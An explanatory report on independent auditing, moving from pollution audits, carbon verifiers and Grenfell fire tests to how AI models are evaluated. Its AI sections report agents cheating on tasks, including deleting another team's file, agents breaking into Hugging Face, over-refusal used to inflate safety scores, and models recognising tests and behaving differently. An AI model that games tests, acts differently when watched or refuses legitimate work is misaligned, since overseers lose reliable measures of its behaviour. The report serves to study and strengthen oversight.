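Automated air monitors make it harder to change a reading afterwards, but someone can still interfere with the air that reaches the sensor. In 2016 environmental officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into the monitors' intakes, and a court later jailed several of them. Officials can also clean the air around a monitor by spraying water or diverting traffic, which is test-specific behaviour much like Volkswagen's.

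Machines therefore also need back-checks. In Gujarat, 355 of the most polluting industrial sites had continuous monitors by the end of 2021, but the regulator had no system for checking that the monitors worked properly, according to CAG of India's *Air Pollution Control by Government of Gujarat*. An inspector could take a portable instrument to a random sample of monitors and compare the readings. This check would be most useful if the inspector answered to someone other than the officials whose careers depend on the results.

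### Carbon project verifiers

Before a carbon project can sell credits, a verifier has to confirm that the developer has calculated them correctly. The developer chooses and pays the verifier, much as plants in Gujarat did with their auditors. The verifier must be on a list approved by the registry that will issue the credits, such as Verra.

*Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (Giles and Coglianese, 2025) argues that the market cannot rely on these verifiers to make credits trustworthy. Giles and Coglianese looked at 95 Verra projects that other researchers or Verra itself had already found to be seriously over-credited. According to Drilled, a climate news outlet, verifiers had carried out 305 audits of these projects, and 21 of Verra's 33 approved verifiers had worked on at least one. The 33 were those active in December 2024 (Transparency International U.S., *Auditing Carbon Offsets*,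 2025).

Verra responded in *Beyond the Headlines* that just four verifiers were responsible for most of the faulty project approvals, and that the 95 projects were less than 4% of all those it had approved. It had suspended four verifiers over problems with 37 rice-growing projects. Verra's figures and Giles and Coglianese's can both be right, because a few verifiers may have made many of the faulty approvals even though most had approved at least one bad project. Neither set shows how often verifiers make mistakes, because Giles and Coglianese chose projects with known problems and nobody has checked a random sample of the others.

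*The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, a podcast interview from the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, draws largely on research about auditing in general to argue that auditors can be biased without being dishonest. In laboratory experiments, auditors who were told to imagine that they worked for the seller in an invented deal leaned towards the seller's view, although they had nothing to gain. In another experiment, researchers asked auditors to explain their reasoning to a panel, hoping that this would make them more careful, but it made the bias worse. Training and codes of conduct may therefore do little to correct a verifier who sincerely believes that the client's forecast is reasonable.

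Someone other than the party seeking certification can pay for the audit, although Verra says that party pays in most industries and asks, "Who else would?" In Gujarat's experiment, a central pool paid. Isometric, a smaller carbon registry than Verra, chooses and pays the verifiers itself and charges the buyers of credits, not the developers. This arrangement removes the developer's influence over the verifier, but some buyers may still prefer plentiful, cheap credits to accurate ones.

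Verra also argues that projects differ too much for anyone to set a standard fee in advance. Gujarat's flat fee worked even though audit costs varied between plants, but carbon projects probably vary more, and some are in remote forests. A registry could deal with this by negotiating each fee itself. That would protect the auditor's independence, because the developer could not use the fee to reward a favourable result.

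In 2024, Renoster, a company that rates carbon credits, proposed a system similar to Gujarat's. According to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), the system would choose verifiers at random, pay them from a global fund and give them bonuses for finding excess credits. Those bonuses would give verifiers a reason to report excess credits even in an honest project. Gujarat's auditors had no reason to exaggerate pollution, because they earned more when their readings matched a second measurement.

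Even fully independent verifiers would not solve the larger problem with baselines, because no back-checker can measure a baseline the way one in Gujarat could measure the smoke in a chimney. Verifiers mostly check whether developers have followed an approved method. Danny Cullenward, a climate economist, told Drilled that when the method is weak, third-party verification is "effectively window dressing". Back-checks would be more useful for observable facts, such as how many households in a cookstove project have and use the stoves. Drilled's reporter found that some Indian projects gave only a state as their users' location, which would make even this check impossible.

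Carbon-market bodies have so far tried to watch verifiers more closely without changing who hires them. Verra began scoring verifiers' performance in 2024 and has since published results for 2025, partly to help developers choose a verifier. Developers may use the scores to find a credible verifier, but they can also use them to avoid the strictest ones if they want an easy audit. *Strengthening high-integrity carbon markets*, the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market's introduction to its July 2026 report on verifiers, lists conflicts of interest and a shortage of qualified auditors among the remaining problems. The UN's new carbon market also lets developers choose and pay their verifiers. Its supervisory body told Drilled that it screens verifiers for conflicts of interest before accrediting them and monitors them afterwards.

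### Fire tests and Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, spread up the outside of the building and killed 72 people. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding panels and insulation. It described how they had manipulated tests and misled customers about the results.

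The clearest example is Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation. To sell the insulation for tall buildings, Celotex wanted to pass a test in which engineers set fire to a full-size section of wall. Its first attempt, in February 2014, failed. In May it tried again with fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards hidden at critical points in the wall, and passed. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), the laboratory that ran the test, then issued a report that did not mention the boards, and the inquiry found that the BRE had been complicit.

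The BRE had been a government laboratory until its privatisation in 1997, and by 2014 manufacturers such as Celotex were its customers. The inquiry found a similar problem at the British Board of Agrément, whose certificates many builders relied on. The board needed to attract and keep manufacturers as clients but also to investigate their products rigorously, and the inquiry concluded that the board had failed to reconcile the two.

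A back-check might well have exposed the Celotex test. If another laboratory had bought the insulation from an ordinary supplier and built the wall described in the report, it would have left out the boards, because the report didn't mention them. The wall might have failed, as the one in February had. But nobody routinely repeated these tests, so a single favourable result could support sales for years.

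The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator that would also test and certify products. The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post-privatisation failings* interpreted this as replacing third-party certification with state certification. In February 2025 the British government accepted the idea of a single regulator but declined to let it test or certify products, because it said this would create a new conflict of interest. A regulator that had certified a dangerous product would have a reason to defend its own certificate. The Gujarat experiment avoided this conflict by separating the jobs. One organisation assigned the auditors, and engineering colleges that never audited the plants repeated the measurements.

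### Who tests AI models

In late 2026, the companies that develop the most capable AI models run most of the safety tests on them. Government institutes and private evaluators also test some models, but they generally need the developer's cooperation to test one before its release or without its usual safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute is the best-known government tester. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it reported how well two OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off could break into a simulated company network. Ordinary customers cannot use the models in that form. METR, a non-profit evaluator, investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An outsider could hardly have reconstructed the agents' actions without OpenAI's records.

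This access can come with conditions. METR disclosed in *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025) that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. Readers cannot rule out that someone changed the findings during such a review, though the requirement does not show that anyone did.

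Developers have several reasons for limiting access. A copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would let a thief run the model without paying for its development. A version without safeguards could help someone carry out cyberattacks if an evaluator failed to keep it secure. Details of how a company trained its model are valuable to competitors, and records of the model's use may contain customers' private information. Supporting an outside evaluation also takes engineers' time, often just before a release.

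These are good reasons to control how evaluators work, but not to let the developer choose them or decide what they conclude. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that technical, physical and legal safeguards could give auditors deeper access at little risk. An evaluator could, for instance, work on the company's premises and take away only the results. A developer could also have the right to remove trade secrets from a report, but not to approve the rest.

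The present arrangements match the Gujarat system best on pay, one of its four parts. Taxpayers fund the UK institute, and METR has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some have given it free access and computing credits. However, access can influence an evaluator much as a fee does. An evaluator that cannot see new models has little to publish, so it may worry that a developer will not invite it back after a harsh report. No one assigns evaluators to developers at random, and no evaluator's income depends on whether a second tester gets the same result.

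Outsiders can back-check some tests of AI models. Once a model is on sale, anyone can open an account and repeat a published test, and the developer may not know which customers are testers. If the developer has not updated the model since the first test, this should be easier than repeating a measurement of factory smoke, which changes from day to day. But outsiders cannot repeat tests on models that a company uses only internally, or tests that need the safeguards switched off.

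An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law of its kind. Compulsory audits have an important advantage over voluntary testing, which developers can avoid by refusing to cooperate.

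However, a yearly independent audit does not necessarily include any of the four parts. Gujarat required one from 1996, with certified auditors and penalties for false reports, and 13 years later the readings were still unreliable. If AI developers choose and pay their auditors, those auditors will face the same pressures. And if the auditors check only whether a company has followed its own safety plan, they could correctly approve a company that followed a bad plan, just as carbon verifiers can correctly approve a project that followed a bad method.

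Copying the Gujarat system exactly would be difficult because few organisations have the skills to audit a frontier AI company, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms to choose from in the first year of the experiment. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn about a client, as the auditor of an AI developer surely would. A state could appoint each auditor for several years, collect the fees from developers itself, and pay a different evaluator to repeat a random sample of the tests without notice.

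## Building AI safety benchmarks that developers will aim at

Even an honest, independent evaluator needs a good test. Most safety tests of AI models are benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. Many of the best-known ones are public, so a developer can read every question before training its next model.

### How a benchmark works

A tester sends the model a set of prompts, such as requests for help with fraud, and a judge marks each answer as safe or unsafe. Some judges are programs that search for phrases like "I can't help with that", but many are language models following written instructions. The score is usually an average, so a model that refuses 470 of 500 harmful requests scores 94%. Other benchmarks check whether a model repeats common misconceptions, or whether it answers harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process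 on a computer.

Developers report safety evaluations in the system cards they publish with new models, such as OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that auditors also use benchmark results when advising on whether to release a model, and that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols. A good score can therefore help a developer with regulators and customers, which makes it a target.

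A model's safety score can rise faster than its actual safety because the model has become more capable in general, has learned the published prompts, or happens to suit the scoring method.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked how far safety benchmarks measure anything other than a model's general ability. Their title is a word for presenting gains in ability as progress on safety. Their method had three steps:

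1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and rescaled the tests so that each had the same average and spread.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these tests on which the models differed most. This single number, the capabilities score, accounted for about 71% of the variation between models.
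3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the same order and −100% means the reverse.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
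| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round safety training | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were at least as closely tied to general ability as a typical ability test. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general ability.

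An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more truthful. But a developer could achieve this just by training a larger model, and then advertise the higher score as the result of safety work. The larger model would probably also know more about biological weapons, so the total risk could rise while the developer published only the scores that improved.

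Warnings from a benchmark's designers may not stop developers from reporting a measure of general ability as a measure of safety. The bias benchmark BBQ contains ambiguous questions, which test for prejudice, and unambiguous ones for comparison. Scores on the unambiguous questions had a 77% correlation with general ability. Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind nevertheless reported these scores as a safety measure.

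The scoring formula can also reward general ability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. A common formula, the Brier score, adds the squared gap between confidence and accuracy to a second term, accuracy × (1 − accuracy), and a lower total is better. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time but always says it is 80% sure, while model B is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure. A scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, and B scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A gets the better score, although only B is perfectly calibrated. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based on the first term alone. A designer can therefore remove most of the influence of general ability by leaving out the second term.

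One objection to this method is that the correlation might reflect developers' safety work rather than ability, since more capable models also tend to be newer and may have had more of that work. Base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, provide a partial check. Their correlation for TruthfulQA was still 70%, so later safety training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

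The objection does show that a correlation depends on the models tested as well as on the benchmark. If developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their most capable models, the correlation for WMDP would change even if its questions stayed the same. A benchmark's designer could even choose the models that give the most flattering figure. Ren and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, and they recommend repeating the analysis as training methods change.

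More recently, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single underlying quality explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. This suggests that a single average safety score has no clear meaning. It does not directly test the earlier result, because they did not compare safety with general ability.

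Models that scored well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests. A developer can therefore raise a refusal score by making the model refuse more of everything. Reporting both kinds of score together would reveal this.

### Safety scores that depend on familiar prompts

Developers train language models on text from the internet, which may include published benchmarks. They may also deliberately train a model on prompts similar to those in a well-known test. If the model learns to refuse those prompts but not others with the same purpose, it will be safer in the test than in ordinary use. Researchers can look for this by writing new prompts and comparing the model's results on them with its results on the original test.

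In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models, which screen requests before they reach the main model, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Every guard model did worse on the new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. The smallest drop was 6.5 percentage points, for one of IBM's models.

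Young suggests that the guard models may have trained on the public prompts, but the two sets also differed in other ways. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as academic research or company business, which may make it harder to recognise. The new set also had a smaller share of harmless prompts, with only 10 out of 145, compared with about 500 in the public set. A guard model that let everything through would therefore have scored about 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a drop of 31 points without having memorised anything. Qwen3Guard's drop is larger than that, but these figures don't show how much of it came from training on the public prompts.

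*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generates new prompts automatically, many of them based on a database of real AI incidents. It compares models' results on these prompts with their scores on an existing public leaderboard. Five widely used models scored at least 93% on the old tests but handled fewer than 70% of the new prompts safely. The table shows three of these models and two others that improved.

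| Model | Old tests | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.8% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 3 | 93.1% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5 | 95.6% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.6% | 99.1% |

The old and new rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.016 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Deniz and colleagues traced this mainly to how the leaderboard calculated its average. Seven of its nine tests measured whether a model refused harmful requests, but the other two measured whether its answers contained harmful language, which favoured different models. When they used only the seven refusal tests, the correlation with the new ranking rose to 0.67. The old refusal tests had therefore ranked the models reasonably well, but averaging them with the other two tests obscured this.

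The large falls do not show that models had memorised the old prompts either, because the researchers selected new prompts partly for difficulty. They preferred prompts that some models handled safely and others did not, which makes it easier to tell models apart but also lowers the average score.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) found a much smaller difference after rewriting the prompts of a 2024 benchmark and adding 21 risk categories from recent laws and policies. The same judge scored 14 models on the English prompts of both versions, giving 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial answer and 0 for full compliance. Scores fell by an average of 0.06. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.20 and Kimi K2's by 0.19, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose by 0.01.

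Using one judge for both versions makes this comparison fairer, though the new prompts could still be harder. Half of the new prompts in the test began with an appeal to authority, a technique for getting around a model's safety training. The small average fall suggests that old prompts are not always badly out of date. But the average also hides large differences between models, so testers should publish the change for each model.

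### When a filter blocks the prompt

The average fall in score in Naphade's test includes two models whose scores could not have fallen. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both versions because a filter in the service blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Without these two models, the average fall is 0.07.

Whether such a filter counts as gaming depends on whether it treats testers and other customers alike. If it blocks the same requests from every customer, it is a real safeguard, even though it is not part of the model. The perfect score then fairly describes the service but not the model. If the filter were stricter with testers than with other customers, it would be test-specific behaviour.

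A perfect score on harmful prompts also does not show that the filter can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because a filter that blocked everything would score the same. Some of Naphade's prompts asked for advice in heavily regulated industries, and most of the other models scored 0.11 or less on these. The filters blocked all of them, so they may also block many legitimate questions. A tester could check this by sending harmless prompts from the same account.

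A filter also protects people only where it is installed. A thief who copied the model could run it without the filter, and the developer's own staff might be able to turn the filter off. A benchmark should therefore report one result with the filter, to show what customers can get from the service, and another without it, to show what the model would do if the filter failed.

### How the judge affects the score

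Khan and Hadfield-Menell took five safety benchmarks and combined each one's prompts with each one's scoring method, making 25 combinations. They tested 13 open models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scoring methods then marked the same answer. The results for one of the five sets of prompts show how much the definition of "unsafe" matters:

| Scoring method | What makes an answer unsafe | Share of answers marked unsafe |
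|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | It gives any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | It is specific and convincing, not a refusal | About 45% |
| HarmEval | It raises an ethical concern | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | It largely complies with a request that breaks policy | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | It contains specific harmful details | About 12% |

For eight of the 13 models, changing the scoring method moved the result more than changing the prompts did. The typical spread was 0.155 across scoring methods and 0.099 across prompts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the finding suggestive because their sample was small.

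The choice of benchmark affected the rankings of models in the middle much more than those at the top and bottom. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two models altered to stop them refusing requests were always among the four least safe. A middle-ranked model adapted for financial work moved across nine of the 13 places. A buyer can therefore trust a benchmark to separate very safe models from very unsafe ones, but should be wary of small differences between similar models. A developer with a model in the middle could improve its ranking by choosing a different benchmark.

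The benchmarks agreed more on some kinds of harm than others. Their rankings of the models had an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. Much of the disagreement was about borderline answers, such as an explanation of how criminals use stolen data that gives no instructions. Some scoring methods treat any substantial explanation as unsafe, while others look for usable steps.

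Judges also make mistakes. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite research in which adding an apology to the start of an answer changed a judge's preference by up to 98%. Deniz and colleagues found that a large Gemma model sometimes began with an ethical warning and then provided all the harmful content. A developer who trained a model to satisfy a judge swayed by such openings could end up with more warnings but no reduction in harmful content.

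Scoring mistakes can also make a model look less safe than it is. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) gave models extra training on multiple-choice questions, and some of the models then replied to harmful requests with a single letter. A widely used judge marked many of these replies as unsafe, although a letter such as "B" doesn't help anyone cause harm.

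Two judges can still agree closely if they apply the same definition of "unsafe". Deniz and colleagues had a second judge score their safety prompts, and no model moved more than two places in the ranking. The definition may therefore matter more than which AI model applies it, though Khan and Hadfield-Menell did not test the two separately.

### What a perfect score can prove

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers in a test. If its true failure rate is *p* and the prompts are independent, the chance of this happening in *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs enough prompts for a model that fails 1% of the time to have no more than a 5% chance of a perfect result:

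0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The answer is therefore 299 prompts without a failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the equivalent numbers for rarer failures:

| Failure rate to rule out | Prompts needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

Dividing three by a failure rate gives the approximate number of test items needed to rule out that rate. Of the eight test sets Kaur examined, seven had at least 299 items, but the largest had only 2,100. Most are big enough to rule out common failures, but all are far too small to rule out rare ones, which may matter most if a single answer could help someone build a weapon. Injury rates have the same weakness, since a few years of low rates are little evidence about the risk of an explosion.

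Similar prompts provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated prompts, because a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others. Testers can estimate the effective number of prompts by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each group of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. For 520 prompts in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is 520 / 1.9, or about 274, which is fewer than the 299 needed to rule out a 1% failure rate.

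Repeating the same prompt has a similar effect. When Anthropic tested Claude 2, an early model, it sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four of the prompts had produced a harmful answer. Kaur points out that this gives a failure rate per prompt but not per answer, and an answer is what a user receives.

Comparing two models takes even more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails 0.5% of the time and one that fails 1% of the time, a tester would need about 3,700 prompts for each. A lead of half a percentage point on a test with a few hundred prompts is therefore weak evidence that one model is safer.

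These calculations apply only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks with about 9,000 questions from real users and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' questions. The difference is partly deliberate, because the benchmarks imitate attackers and most users are not attackers. But attackers look for prompts that work, so a model that fails on 1% of a fixed list could fail much more often against someone determined to find a weakness.

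### Secret and renewed prompts

The most direct way to stop models from learning a test is to keep its prompts secret. Kaur recommends that independent bodies maintain and control access to held-out tests, whose items developers have not seen. But outside researchers cannot check secret prompts for mistakes, and may have to trust the tester's claim that they are a fair sample. The prompts also become less secret with use, because a tester who sends them through a developer's own service gives the developer a copy.

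Testers can instead keep replacing the prompts. Deniz and colleagues generated their safety test three times and got very similar rankings, so fresh prompts need not make the results unstable. If the new prompts are varied enough, training for the test might even improve safety. Training a model to refuse thousands of differently worded requests for help with fraud probably makes it safer, while training it on 50 published requests may not. A narrow generator would be easier to game, because the developer could learn its patterns.

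New prompts also let a test cover new dangers. Naphade's additions include the theft of AI models' weights and cyberattacks that AI systems carry out on their own. But if a benchmark changes every year, nobody can tell from the raw scores whether models are improving.

Publishing results on old and new prompts separately can help show whether a model is familiar with the old ones, but a lower score on the new prompts can also mean that they are harder. Testing a model trained before the old prompts were published can help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose it scores 70% on the old prompts and 62% on the new ones. It cannot have memorised either set, so the eight-point drop suggests that the new prompts are harder. If a later model drops from 90% to 70%, the difference in difficulty would explain about 8 of the 20 points, and the other 12 would need another explanation, such as familiarity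 with the old prompts. This estimate is rough, since harder prompts do not lower every model's score by the same amount.

### Allowing for how hard each prompt is

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, deals with difficulty more carefully. In the version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, the chance that a model gives the safe answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

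Here θ is the model's ability, meaning its tendency to give the answer the benchmark rewards, *b* is the prompt's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the prompt separates stronger models from weaker ones. If *a* is 1 and the model's ability is one unit above the prompt's difficulty, the model has a 73% chance of answering safely. On a prompt one unit harder, the same model's chance falls to 50%.

Researchers estimate the difficulty of each prompt from the answers of many models. They can then compare models that have answered different prompts, which would be useful for a test that keeps changing. If one model does much worse on new prompts than its estimated ability predicts, it may have learned the old ones. But the method would not reveal a problem that all the models shared. If every developer had trained on the old prompts, researchers would estimate that the new ones were harder.

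The method can also make testing much cheaper. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose each prompt based on the model's previous answers and needed only about ten to estimate its full score on some benchmarks, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. Using fewer prompts per test could also help a secret collection last longer, although the most informative prompts would come up often and be the most useful for a developer to learn.

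Ten prompts are enough for a rough comparison of how strict two models are, but not to show that failures are rare. A model that passes all ten independent prompts could still have a failure rate of 25%. A short test also has the same faults as the benchmark it imitates, so if the full benchmark gives a high score to a model that refuses everything, the short one will too.

### Gray Swan's tracker

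The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, combines several of these remedies. Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks, keep the prompts private and test new models as they come out. The tracker began with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

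A gap that large is unlikely to be a scoring artifact, but small differences are less reliable. The overall rate is an average across the 25 scenarios, so an agent that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. Its rank among the best models could therefore depend on a single scenario. The count also depends on how much cheating the judge detects. The UK AI Security Institute treats its own counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

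Another of Gray Swan's benchmarks measures how often a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is 1.4%. If attempts were independent, 50 attempts would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may block an account after the first few, but a persistent attacker can still pose a serious risk even when the rate per attempt is low.

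The tracker's main advantage is that every developer faces the same private test and none can choose which results to publish. Keeping the prompts private makes it hard for a model to learn them in advance, but the model may still detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

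## Testing AI models that can tell they are being tested

An AI model that has never seen a test's questions may still recognise that it is being tested. When testers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an almost empty database, for example, the model wrote that this might be "a test scenario", according to the February 2026 system card from its developer, Anthropic. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score describes only how it behaves during tests.

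### Asking, reading and probing

The most direct way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first broad measurement of this kind in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of the nine leading models they tested had an AUROC of 0.83, which means that, given one random test transcript and one random real one, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The highest AUROC on transcripts of AI agents at work was 0.95.

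Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026) repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether it seemed to arise from a genuine need, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each recognised tests better than the same company's older models in the study.

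These figures depend partly on the researchers' materials. Li and colleagues found that using a fixed set of questions could lower a model's AUROC by up to 0.08 compared with questions chosen to suit it. Every model also tended to rate real conversations as more natural when a Claude model had written the answers, so the choice of transcripts could change which model ranked highest. The method relies on models answering honestly, and the question itself may give them the idea of a test. A model that can recognise a test when asked might never consider whether it is being tested while doing a task, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit.

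A second method looks for mentions of testing in the reasoning that many models write before they answer. This can catch awareness while it might be affecting the answer, but it misses anything the model does not write down. The UK AI Security Institute used both methods on three Claude models, and Anthropic published the results in the Opus 4.6 system card:

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
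|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being tested, unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 was the best of the three models at recognising a test, but anyone who counted only the mentions would conclude that it was much less aware than the older ones.

The third method examines a model's internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in the model's activity between the paired prompts to get a direction, *v*, that represents the contrast between real use and a test. A new prompt that produces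 activity *a* gets the score *a · v*. In all six open models they tested, the score separated benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it recognised a test, and the correlation between the internal score and stated awareness stayed below 0.19. Some of the internal signal may also come from the layout of benchmark questions rather than their purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Devbunova which found that standard probes of this kind mainly tracked the format of the prompt. Outsiders usually cannot use the method on leading commercial models because they have no access to the models' internal activity.

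A prompt's format can also mislead researchers who ask models whether they are being tested. Nayan and colleagues studied 37 open models and found that 24 recognised tests better than chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in the 2025 study. When the researchers mixed test-like and casual formats across both real and test prompts, the best AUROC fell to 0.622, and several models that had seemed good at recognising tests did no better than chance. Training models to follow instructions increased their awareness of tests more than making them larger did.

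### What awareness does to safety scores

In *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026), a study posted on the LessWrong forum, Aranguri and Bloom argue that models look safer when they say they are being tested. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, a follow-up by other researchers, reports that the first study found open models mentioned a test in about 3% to 6% of runs, and refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those runs.

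The effect on an average score would be small. If a model mentioned testing in 6% of runs and refused 18 points more often in those runs, its overall refusal rate would rise by 0.06 × 18, or about 1.1 points. Some of the 18-point difference might not come from awareness of testing, because the prompts that look most like tests may also be the ones models are most likely to refuse anyway.

But a model's unstated awareness of being tested could have a larger effect. Researchers have looked for this effect by telling models that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat. Jonnalagadda (2026), whose findings also appear in *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, told models that safety researchers would review their answers. Nayan and colleagues put different introductions before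 200 harmful requests and averaged the results of 35 open models.

| Model | What the prompt said | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | The task is part of a benchmark | Cheating fell from 34% to 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | The task is part of a benchmark | Cheating fell from 57% to 53% |
| Qwen3-235B | Safety researchers will review the answer | Refusals of harmful requests rose by 22 points |
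| Claude Opus 4.7 | Safety researchers will review the answer | Refusals of harmful requests fell by about 34 points |
| 35 open models | A grader will assess the answer | Compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2% |
| 35 open models | The situation is real | Compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 12.2% |

Knowing about a test does not always make a model look safer. Opus 4.7 looked much less safe when it was told about the review, and Jonnalagadda found no overall effect across eight models. The open models were more cautious when told about a grader than with no introduction, but slightly more cautious again when told that the situation was real. A tester who compared the grader introduction only with no introduction would have concluded that tests overstate these models' safety. Comparing the two introductions suggests a difference of one point in the other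 direction.

When Nayan and colleagues described the same requests to one model as hypothetical instead of real, its clear refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7%. Most of the drop was offset by more ambiguous answers, and full compliance hardly changed. In another model, a hypothetical introduction raised compliance by 30 percentage points. Only 21 of the 140 comparisons they made between introductions were statistically significant.

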